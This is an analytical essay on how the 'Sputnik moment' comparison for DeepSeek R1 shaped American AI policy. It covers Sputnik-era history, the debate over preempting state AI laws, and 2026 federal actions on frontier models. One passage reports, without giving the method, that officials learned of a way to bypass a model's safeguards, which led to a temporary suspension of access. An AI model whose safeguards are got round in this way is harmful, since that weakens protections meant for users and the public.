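Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, describe a study of how people in both countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared four bodies of text: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, discussions on the American forum Reddit, and discussions on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In each they looked at how writers connected physical things, such as chips, data centers and model weights, to political stories about sovereignty, scale and openness. The clearest contrast concerned the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used:

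| Source | Dominant view of the chips |
|---|---|
| US government | A point of control that leaks |
| Reddit | A factor in Nvidia's share price |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Zhihu | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

A House committee on China and Chinese state media drew opposite conclusions from R1 about export controls. The committee saw R1 as a reason to tighten them. It accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet treated R1 as proof that the controls could not hold Chinese AI back, and a Xinhua article said the model had come out of nowhere and put China in the lead. Engineers on Zhihu were pleased with R1 but less triumphant. They pointed out that DeepSeek still relied on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Their view fits better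 than Xinhua's with the complaint by DeepSeek's chief executive that chip bans were his main problem.

Liu and Widder see the reasoning as circular because officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and later cite the results as proof of the race. Their example is the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the export controls. DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials took this success as grounds for more controls. Similarly, R1 seemed to show that a developer could manage with less computing power, yet American officials concluded that the country had to build data centers faster.

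The study is good evidence that "Sputnik moment" was one interpretation among several, and that it came more naturally to officials than to engineers or investors. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that the race does not exist independently of the commentary. Two countries can compete whatever their citizens say about it, and disagreement over what a chip means does not determine how well a model performs. The four sources also differ in kind. A government report has a different purpose from a forum post, and people who discuss Nvidia's shares on Reddit do not represent the American public as a whole.

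### Kimi K3 and the gap in 2026

The phrase "Sputnik moment" returned in July 2026. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Within a day, it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). No Chinese model had led that ranking before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

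The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) draws a different lesson from the comparison. It argues that the alarm over K3 forced Silicon Valley to admit the strategic value of open models, and that the best response is for American companies to build better ones. It opposes a ban on Chinese models because American researchers would lose access to them while developers everywhere else could still use them. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of violating export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. The commentary treats the accusation as unproven and adds that, if true, it shows how easily the controls can be evaded.

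K3 was a stronger case than R1 in one respect, because it took first place outright from a leading American model, though only in one kind of programming. The best American models were still ahead overall in late 2026, and the size of their lead depends on the measure. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts Chinese models at roughly 90% of the capability of American ones for a fraction of the price, but this is an impression rather than a test result. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, similarly describes Chinese laboratories as working close to the frontier despite severe limits on computing power.

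China is further behind in computing power. Leading founders of Chinese AI companies estimate that the shortage puts their country about two years behind the United States, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). If the estimate refers to the quality of released models, where the lag looks more like months, it is hard to reconcile with K3's coding result. It is more believable as a measure of what Chinese companies have enough computing power to train, test and run for customers. The founders also have a reason to stress the shortage, since it strengthens the case for more government help with chips.

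China does best on a third measure, adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other model family on Hugging Face. That lead depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and the Chinese government may not let them do so indefinitely. Cheung and Wang expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If that happens, a future Chinese breakthrough could resemble Sputnik more closely than R1 did, because Americans could see the result but not download it.

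## What the United States did after Sputnik

The United States government had expected a Soviet satellite, and President Dwight Eisenhower spent much of the year after Sputnik trying to keep the response small. Many people nevertheless remember the launch as a surprise that frightened the country into catching up.

### The rocket behind the satellite

Sputnik worried the American military because its rocket, the R-7, was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), built to carry a nuclear warhead. The Soviet Union had announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, but some American officials doubted it. After the launch, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the New York Times that "only technically ignorant people can doubt this". The second Sputnik, launched on November 3 with a dog on board, weighed about 508 kilograms, six times as much as the first. A rocket that could lift it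 could also send a missile 5,000 miles.

The R-7 was less advanced as a weapon than it looked. *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of his presidency, explains that Soviet engineers needed such a powerful rocket partly because they could not yet make small instruments or light alloys. Their warheads were still too big to fit on it, and its guidance was too poor to hit a target reliably. Eisenhower and his advisers did not know this in October 1957.

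### What officials knew beforehand

Ryan and Keeley reviewed the government's early warnings in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, written for the CIA's journal. In December 1955, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In a second estimate, in March 1957, analysts concluded that the Soviets could do so that year and would probably make "a major effort" to be first. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, also briefed the president on the subject several times.

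The estimates covered what the Soviet Union could do but gave no launch date. In July 1957 Dulles wrote to the Defense Department that there was too little evidence to give odds on the timing. A 1958 CIA review described the agency's pride when its estimate came true, and added, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." Most of Congress had no warning, because the CIA had briefed only a few senior members.

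The intelligence historian Vince Houghton was somewhat skeptical of this account. In Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), he said that agencies sometimes produce such documents to protect themselves from blame. The CIA had a reason to pick flattering ones, but its analysts wrote the estimates before the launch, so hindsight could have affected only which ones it released.

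Officials also knew that coming second could hurt the country's standing. A National Security Council paper that Eisenhower approved in May 1955 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to orbit a satellite. Eisenhower still put other goals ahead of speed. His administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, a new rocket that would not be ready before 1958. Officials expected Vanguard to offer better scientific instruments, and a separate program would keep military technology secret and avoid distracting the missile engineers.

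In September 1956, the Army's Jupiter-C rocket rose 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. Four days after Sputnik's launch, the deputy defense secretary told Eisenhower that the Army could have put a satellite in orbit a year or more earlier. The United States had the technology to launch first, and came second largely because it chose Vanguard over the Army's rocket.

### Eisenhower and his critics

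At a press conference on October 9, Eisenhower said that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota". He added, less famously, that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, "and that is important" (transcript, *The President's News Conference*, 1957).

Eisenhower stayed calm partly because of photographs from the U-2, a secret spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956. They showed that the Soviets were still testing their ICBMs and had made no preparations to deploy them. Dulles advised him to tell the public about the flights. Eisenhower refused because disclosing them would have put the program at risk, so he could not show Americans his best evidence.

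Democrats in Congress attacked Eisenhower. Senator Stuart Symington blamed budget cuts for what he called "growing Communist superiority" in missiles, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on November 25. Both were leading candidates for their party's next presidential nomination. The Gaither Committee added to the pressure. Eisenhower had asked it to study bomb shelters, but it went on to review all of American defense. It recommended spending another $3 billion to $5 billion a year and raising the first order of ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its secret report leaked to the Washington Post in December and strengthened the belief in a Soviet lead, the so-called missile gap.

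Historians disagree about how far the public shared the alarm. Launius writes in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, a history for NASA, that "hysteria" is the only word that begins to capture the mood. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic. In his view, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and defense companies and scientists joined in because they saw a chance to get government money.

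A survey from the time supports Mieczkowski. Claude Robinson found that 40% of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and that 80% believed their country was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. However, some of his data came from after the first American satellite, when people had more reason to feel calm. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* says the furor took several days to build, while opinion-makers worked out what Sputnik meant, which also suggests that much of the alarm started with them.

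### New agencies, schools and research money

On November 7, 1957, Eisenhower announced that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser. The larger measures came in 1958:

| Measure | Date | Money | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Founded February 7 | About $520 million at the start | Space and missile-defense projects in the armed services |
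| NASA | Signed July 29, opened October 1 | $100 million a year from its predecessor | An aviation research agency |
| National Defense Education Act | Signed September 2 | About $1 billion over four years | A plan to improve science and mathematics teaching |
| Larger National Science Foundation budget | From July 1 | $133 million, up from $50 million | A budget that was growing quickly |
| Larger defense budget | Winter of 1957–58 | About $2 billion extra | Several missile programs |

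Defense Secretary Neil McElroy created ARPA (now DARPA) mainly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over space and missile defense. *The Sputnik surprise*, the agency's own account, traces its founding to the launch. But part of ARPA's early budget was money the services would have spent anyway. By 1960 most of its space projects had gone to NASA or back to the services, and its budget had fallen by more than half. ARPA survived by funding longer-term research, including the computer network from which the internet developed.

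NASA's creation depended more on the shock of Sputnik. As late as February 4, 1958, Eisenhower wanted to leave space to the Defense Department. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders. Killian and the other science advisers persuaded him that a civilian agency should run the nonmilitary work, while several senators were promoting their own plans. Congress built NASA out of an aviation research body founded in 1915. According to American Foreign Relations, an online encyclopedia, NASA started with that body's 8,000 employees and three major laboratories.

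The education act had been in the works the longest. For years the Senate had passed bills for federal aid to schools, but the House had blocked them amid disputes over race, religion and federal control. Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to switch their focus from school buildings to science and mathematics teaching.

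Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, saw that the satellite could break the deadlock. In *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an interview with the Senate Historical Office, he recalls urging his chairman, Lister Hill, in a memo to seize the opportunity. He also takes credit for the act's title, which he thought was horrible but effective: "How could you attack it?" The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center confirms that he suggested promoting the bill as a defense measure.

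The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. It also authorized 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. Eisenhower had proposed 10,000 undergraduate scholarships a year, but the House replaced them with loans. Section 2 barred federal officials from controlling what schools taught (Federal Education Policy, *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, 2011).

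Funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research and science education, rose from $49.5 million in fiscal 1958 to $132.9 million in fiscal 1959, according to NSF figures. The NSF timeline attributes this increase to Sputnik. But funding had grown almost as fast in the fiscal year that ended three months before the launch, from $16.0 million to $38.6 million. Sputnik may have mattered more in sustaining that growth, since funding reached $500.3 million in 1968.

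Federal research spending on defense, space and nuclear energy rose from under $5 billion in 1959 to more than $13 billion in 1964. That was over twice what the trend of the late 1950s would have produced. Sputnik was not the only cause, because part of the money went to the Moon program, which President Kennedy proposed in 1961 after the Soviet Union put the first person in space.

None of the new institutions helped the United States reach orbit. The Army launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on January 31, 1958, a week before ARPA existed. It used the Jupiter-C, a rocket it had already flown in 1956. The new agencies and the education act came after the launch, so the quick recovery is poor evidence that they worked.

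### Regulation and treaties

The main measures of 1958 were public spending, new agencies and support for education. The response did not include deregulation. In Robinson's survey, most people at the time blamed the American lag in missiles on science teaching, national complacency and rivalry between the armed services rather than regulation.

Eisenhower did oppose new economic controls. When the National Security Council discussed the Gaither Report, he asked whether the committee wanted to impose them and reminded the council that he had lifted earlier controls when he took office. He feared that a permanent war footing would damage the economy on which American defense depended. That concern is a reason to avoid a wartime economy, but it does not show that deregulation helped the country catch up.

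The American response to Sputnik is therefore a precedent mainly for changes to research budgets, science teaching and the way government organizes its technical programs. It does not directly support a proposal only to lighten regulation.

The United States also made agreements with its rival. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming the Moon as territory. Neither treaty restricted ICBMs.

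Sputnik was not the main cause of either treaty. Fear of radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did more to bring about the test ban. But ARPA's research on detecting nuclear explosions was closely tied to the negotiations, because each side wanted to know whether the other was cheating. Sputnik set a precedent for the 1967 treaty's rule that all countries may use space freely, since no government had protested when the satellite passed over its territory. The United States agreed to these treaties' limits while spending heavily to compete with the Soviet Union.

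### Whether the response was wise

In *The Sputnik Challenge*, the historian Robert Divine concluded that events had "fully justified" Eisenhower's refusal to take extreme measures, but he criticized the president for failing to convince Americans that they were safe. *Eisenhower for Our Time* largely agrees, and counts the extra $2 billion for defense as something of a victory because the Gaither Committee had wanted more. David Snead argued that the committee made a basic mistake by calling for large increases without considering how likely a Soviet attack was.

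There is also a case that Eisenhower did too little before the launch. Karl Weber, who wrote a history of the CIA's scientific office in 1972, complained that the administration had ignored the political value of being first. Eisenhower later admitted that using the Army's rocket from the beginning would have been easier.

Launius writes that Sputnik created "an illusion of a technological gap", which prompted new spending and new agencies. A mistaken belief can still lead to useful programs, so it makes sense to judge each measure separately. The extra defense spending is the hardest to justify, because Eisenhower had better information than his critics and thought it unnecessary. There was a case for better science teaching and more university research whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.

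If Divine is right, anyone who invokes Sputnik today should measure the gap before deciding how much to spend, and explain the findings to the public. Measuring the gap should be easier for AI than it was for missiles, at least when the rival publishes its model. Mieczkowski's account is a reason to ask who gains from the alarm, which is fair to ask because a venture capitalist with investments in AI helped spread the Sputnik comparison.

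McClure drew the more opportunistic lesson that people with a worthwhile program should have it ready when the public is worried, because such a chance "would never come again". His own act also shows the danger of this approach. Just before the committee finished its work, a Republican aide proposed a loyalty oath for professors who received money under the act. McClure believed the aide was trying to impress Senator Barry Goldwater and keep his job. Hill accepted the oath, expecting to remove it later, but the House embraced it and it became law. The oath caused an uproar at the universities, and people from Harvard, Yale and elsewhere testified against it in the next session of Congress.

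## The argument from Sputnik to lighter regulation

Congress and President Eisenhower responded to Sputnik with research money, new agencies and support for science teaching. In 2025, some of the people who compared R1 to Sputnik wanted fewer rules for American AI companies instead. Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case for this on April 8 in testimony at a House science subcommittee hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive".

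### Thierer's testimony

Ten months earlier, Thierer had told another committee that Americans were lucky not to have to worry yet about a Chinese "Sputnik moment". With R1, he now said, "my worst fears came true". He added that three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Manus, had announced strong AI systems within two months of R1. His argument has four premises:

1. China has caught up with the United States in AI, or nearly so.
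2. Leadership in AI brings economic and military power, and spreads the leader's values.
3. State and federal rules would slow American developers down.
4. Light regulation of the internet in the 1990s gave the United States its lead in digital technology.

Thierer concluded that Congress should write a national framework that either overrides state AI laws (preemption) or bars states from enforcing them for a fixed period (a moratorium).

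This was one of eight recommendations. He also wanted Congress to support open-source AI, attract foreign engineers, and give agencies the resources to handle new problems such as cyberattacks. He did not expect export controls to hold back all Chinese progress, and he rejected "industrial policy gimmicks" because "we won't beat China by copying China". But in an essay attached to his testimony, he called the growing patchwork of state and local rules "perhaps the greatest policy threat" to American AI innovation.

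### China's progress and American rules

Thierer overstated China's position when he said it had caught up. R1 matched the best commercially available American model in mathematics and most programming, but American AI was still ahead overall. A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the United States was in front and China not far behind, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The argument still holds, since a close race would be enough to make delays harmful.

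It is harder to explain why China's progress should count against American regulation. The United States had few binding AI rules in force when DeepSeek released R1, so heavy regulation could not have been the reason American companies had lost much of their lead.

Thierer could reply that he was warning about future laws, and that with rivals this close, the country could no longer risk the mistakes it had so far avoided. That position is coherent, but it makes R1 a reason to worry about delay in general. R1 provides no evidence about whether state laws would cause much delay.

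The premise about power also supports a narrower conclusion than Thierer drew. He relied partly on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, for the idea that a country gains from technologies like electricity or computing when they spread through the whole economy. If so, how many hospitals, factories and government offices use AI well matters more than which company releases the best model first. Colorado's law on AI in hiring and lending could plausibly slow that spread, but a safety rule for the few companies that build the largest models would affect it much less.

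### Evidence that rules slow developers

Thierer measured the threat from the states by counting bills. He put the number at well over 600 in February 2025 and almost 1,000 by April, including local proposals. But most bills never become law, and he did not estimate in his testimony what a typical state AI law would cost a developer.

State laws could plausibly cause harm even if none of them is strict. A company usually sells the same model across the country, so it must either satisfy the most demanding state or maintain different versions. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, had warned a few days before the hearing that there could soon be "50 different standards" for safe AI. The resulting legal costs burden small companies most. For frontier developers, which build the most capable models, these costs are small compared with the cost of chips.

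There is little sign that regulation has greatly slowed frontier developers. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while the reporting requirement in Biden's order was in force. California then passed a milder law than the one its governor had vetoed. Since January 2026, that law has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and American companies have continued to release stronger models.

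Defenders of lighter regulation can fairly object that these rules were mild and mostly about disclosure, so their effects show little about what licensing or strict liability would do. It is also impossible to count the companies that founders decided not to start because of the rules. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that any binding rule would make the United States lose its lead, but it does not show how much harm a strict rule would do.

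### DeepSeek under Chinese rules

DeepSeek reached the frontier in a country with stricter national AI rules than the United States had. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Regulators had registered about 300 such services by the end of 2024.

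David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, overlooked these rules when he commented on R1. He said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China's rules had taken effect two months before Biden signed his order and were more demanding for a company with a public chatbot. Thierer described part of this burden, writing that DeepSeek had to censor R1 to satisfy the Communist Party. But he treated the censorship as a threat to free speech abroad and did not consider what it implied about regulation and speed.

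Thierer's side has good replies. The Chinese rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so DeepSeek could train and test its models without prior approval. The rules mainly restrict what a chatbot tells users about politics, which has little to do with solving mathematics problems. They also apply nationally, while Thierer's complaint was about many states with different rules, so China's example might even support his call for a single national framework.

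DeepSeek's success shows that a company can reach the frontier under binding rules. Some China specialists had believed that censorship would make this impossible. But the success does not show that the rules did not slow the company down, because no one knows how quickly DeepSeek would have progressed without them.

### The internet of the 1990s

In Thierer's argument, Sputnik is a reason for alarm but not a precedent for deregulation. To show that light regulation helps a country win, he turned to a second historical analogy, the mid-1990s, when a Republican Congress and President Bill Clinton created what he called "a flexible governance approach for online commerce and speech".

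Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, gave the most detailed version of this analogy at a hearing on May 8, 2025. He described a national choice between America's tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control policies of Europe" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025, transcript). He credited American success on the internet to the deregulation in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Clinton's trade policy, and a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. By 2000, he said, the United States had recorded five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment.

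Cruz's version of the history has some support. The 1996 act included Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. YouTube and Facebook probably could not have grown as they did if they had been liable for every upload. The Clinton administration also told agencies in 1997 to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.

But the 1990s are a poor precedent for a long, broad pause in state regulation. Cruz described the tax moratorium as lasting ten years, but Congress passed it for three years and then extended it several times before making it permanent in 2016. It also covered only taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online sales, leaving states free to enforce laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection. In 1998, the year it first passed the moratorium, Congress also passed new national rules on children's privacy and copyright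 online.

Cruz also proposed a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies test products under relaxed rules, and said he was modeling it on the early internet. The privacy lawyer Cobun Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in an analysis for IAPP, a professional association, that the 1990s internet never had an explicit sandbox.

The comparison with Europe carries most of the causal argument. In Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that the American and European economies were virtually the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He blames a European system of "heavy-handed prior approval" for the lack of large technology companies there. There are three problems with this:

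- The European Union's main law on online services, passed in 2000, prohibits member states from requiring prior approval for them. It also limits the liability of companies that host other people's content, though less generously than Section 230.
- Measured in dollars, the European Union's economy was still larger than the American one in 2008. The gap opened after the financial crisis, and exchange rates explain part of it.
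- Cruz himself names shale oil and gas as one of the two causes of American growth, and internet regulation had nothing to do with that.

The United States had other advantages in the 1990s. It already had Intel, Microsoft and Cisco, a large venture capital industry, and a single market in one language. The internet had grown out of ARPA's computer network, a product of the response to Sputnik. Thierer also recommends attracting foreign engineers, which implies that talent matters too. Light regulation probably helped American internet companies, but the record does not show that it was decisive.

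This analogy is also in tension with the premise that AI determines military power. Thierer calls AI a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications, whereas online shopping had only civilian ones. The US government did regulate encryption, the one part of the early internet with clear military value, by tightly restricting exports of strong encryption software until 2000. Many engineers considered those controls a failure, which supports Thierer's case against export controls. But the more dangerous AI is, the less useful e-commerce is as a guide to regulating it.

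The internet analogy nevertheless spread easily because companies could use it to make a specific request. On the day of Cruz's hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed his comparison and offered to work with him.

### Other conclusions from the same event

People who agreed that R1 was a warning supported very different policies:

| Speaker | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, Democratic leader in the Senate | Bipartisan AI legislation |
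| Randall Schriver, vice chair of the Commission | Tighter export controls |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | A ban on AI imports from and exports to China |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | Repeal of Biden's AI order |
| Adam Thierer | A national framework to preempt or pause state AI laws |

Schumer was asking legislators to do more, and Thierer wanted them to stop states from doing more.

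Schriver told Axios that the timing of the news about DeepSeek was "really quite helpful" because the administration was reviewing export controls. He did not treat competition with China as a reason to rule out regulation at home, and he doubted that Trump's officials were "completely allergic" to it. He said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead. Thierer, by contrast, argued that export controls might speed up the development of China's chip industry, and that Hawley's proposed ban would damage American companies abroad.

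A government could adopt some of these proposals together, such as tightening export controls and preempting state laws, and the Trump administration tried versions of both. But the Sputnik comparison does not help in choosing among them. Each speaker used it to support a policy that needed its own justification, which Thierer at least tried to provide with the internet analogy.

### The Senate hearing and the moratorium

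Cruz had called the May hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). The witnesses were Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-center company CoreWeave. Cruz said all four agreed that European-style regulation would be disastrous for AI. They knew the industry well, but their companies also stood to gain from lighter rules.

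The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, accepted the goal of beating China but proposed different means. She wanted money for the National Science Foundation, more electricity and electricians, and technical standards for AI. Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary of the hearing, shows that senators also discussed privacy, copyright and faked images. Cruz opposed even voluntary standards and compared government guidance documents to "something out of Orwell".

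Within days, House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions. This was what Thierer had asked for, but without the national framework. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote.

In the Senate, a budget bill can pass by a simple majority only if each part mainly concerns money, so Cruz rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband funds. State officials from both parties, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, objected to losing their states' protections when Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

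Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that made exceptions for children's safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they would lose. But the outcome shows that the argument about competing with China was not enough to win over senators who had specific state laws to protect. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and competing with China would not give her constituents the same protection.

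### The Action Plan and the December order

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published the action plan that Trump had requested in January. Its signatories, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, called it "our roadmap to victory" in an AI race that was "America's to win". They also compared that race to the space race, which is the closest the plan comes to mentioning Sputnik. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes three orders that Trump signed to accompany the plan. One sped up permits for data centers, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third concerned political bias in models the government buys.

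The plan took a softer approach to the states than the moratorium. It advised agencies to avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome rules, but accepted "prudent" state laws. It also included government activity that Thierer's slogan of freedom to innovate does not cover, such as testing frontier models for national security risks and enforcing export controls more strictly.

Cruz returned to legislation on September 10. In prepared remarks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*), he proposed a framework to prevent conflicting state rules and introduced the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let a company request a two-year waiver from a federal regulation that obstructed its use of AI, provided the company took responsibility for reducing risks to health and consumers. Cruz stressed that fraud and other illegal conduct would stay illegal. The bill would mostly help companies that use AI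 in regulated fields like medicine and finance, since few federal regulations applied to building a model.

A second attempt to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defense bill, failed in early December 2025. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court ruling or an act of Congress.

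### Whether the comparison influenced policy

The main policies and arguments predated R1. Trump had revoked Biden's order before R1 caused any alarm, so Sacks could only say afterward that R1 made the repeal more important. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* shows that Cruz had warned, while Democrats still controlled the Senate, that regulation would put the country behind China. Thierer had proposed a moratorium in 2024.

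Cruz argued for lighter regulation without the Sputnik comparison. His opening statement on May 8 mentions China repeatedly and discusses the internet at length, but it mentions neither Sputnik nor DeepSeek. The same is true of his September remarks.

There is better evidence that R1 made an existing argument more persuasive, or at least more prominent. Before the May hearing, Alper and Godoy reported for Reuters that the American technology industry had "seized on" DeepSeek to lobby for favorable policies. Thierer complained in February that no recent proposal in Congress dealt with state AI laws. On April 7 R Street recommended a moratorium in comments to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in May that committee wrote one into the budget bill. This sequence is consistent with advocates using an opening that R1 created, much as Stewart McClure had used Sputnik to pass the education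 act.

It is also consistent with R1 having made little difference. Republicans had just won the White House and both houses of Congress, the number of state bills was rising quickly, and Obernolte already wanted national rules. Khong used records of closed meetings to study the Korea analogy, but such records are not public for 2025. Without them, or a legislator who changed position and gave R1 as the reason, researchers cannot separate the comparison's effect from that of the election and ordinary lobbying.

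### Federal limits on frontier models in 2026

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was considering its own oversight of frontier models. It had sent Congress a framework for national AI rules in March, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). It then drafted an order that would let the government examine new models before release, because models had become good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit.

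Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to endanger that lead (PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026)). Some people familiar with the plans said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend (Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)).

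In 2025, advocates such as Thierer wanted lighter rules because China had caught up. Trump's stated reason for wanting them in 2026 was that China had not. Someone who believes that speed always matters can consistently hold both views, but then the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap or on an event such as R1 that reveals it.

Trump signed a weaker version of the order on June 2. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. In the order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), Trump credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation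 with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees' access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

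The directive relied on export-control powers, which the government was not known to have used this way before, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Officials did not publish the directive (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so most of what is known about its contents comes from Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day.

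OpenAI accepted a milder limit. On June 26, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whom it had identified to officials. Constantin (2026) put their number at about 20 in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. The models became public on July 9, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

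These cases are the clearest evidence that government action can delay frontier models. Anthropic's customers lost access for nearly three weeks, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Both delays were short compared with the gap of about four months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and R1. But Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the directive to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A permanent rule of that kind would do far more damage than these two delays did.

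State law caused neither delay, so the preemption that Thierer recommended would not have prevented them. The lack of a federal statute did not protect Anthropic from intervention, and it meant the company had no public standard to meet and no set procedure for challenging the decision. Anthropic responded by supporting a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. A defender of light regulation could answer that officials would block models more often if they had a standing power to do so. But the events of June suggest that officials who are worried enough will find a power to use even without such a law.

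Congress was meanwhile considering a shorter preemption. On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft came with federal provisions, including a legal basis for some existing AI programs (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

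The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, when Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a continuing court fight over Colorado's statute. By then, the privacy group EPIC had opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the December order. It argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

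## The Commission's proposal and what came of it

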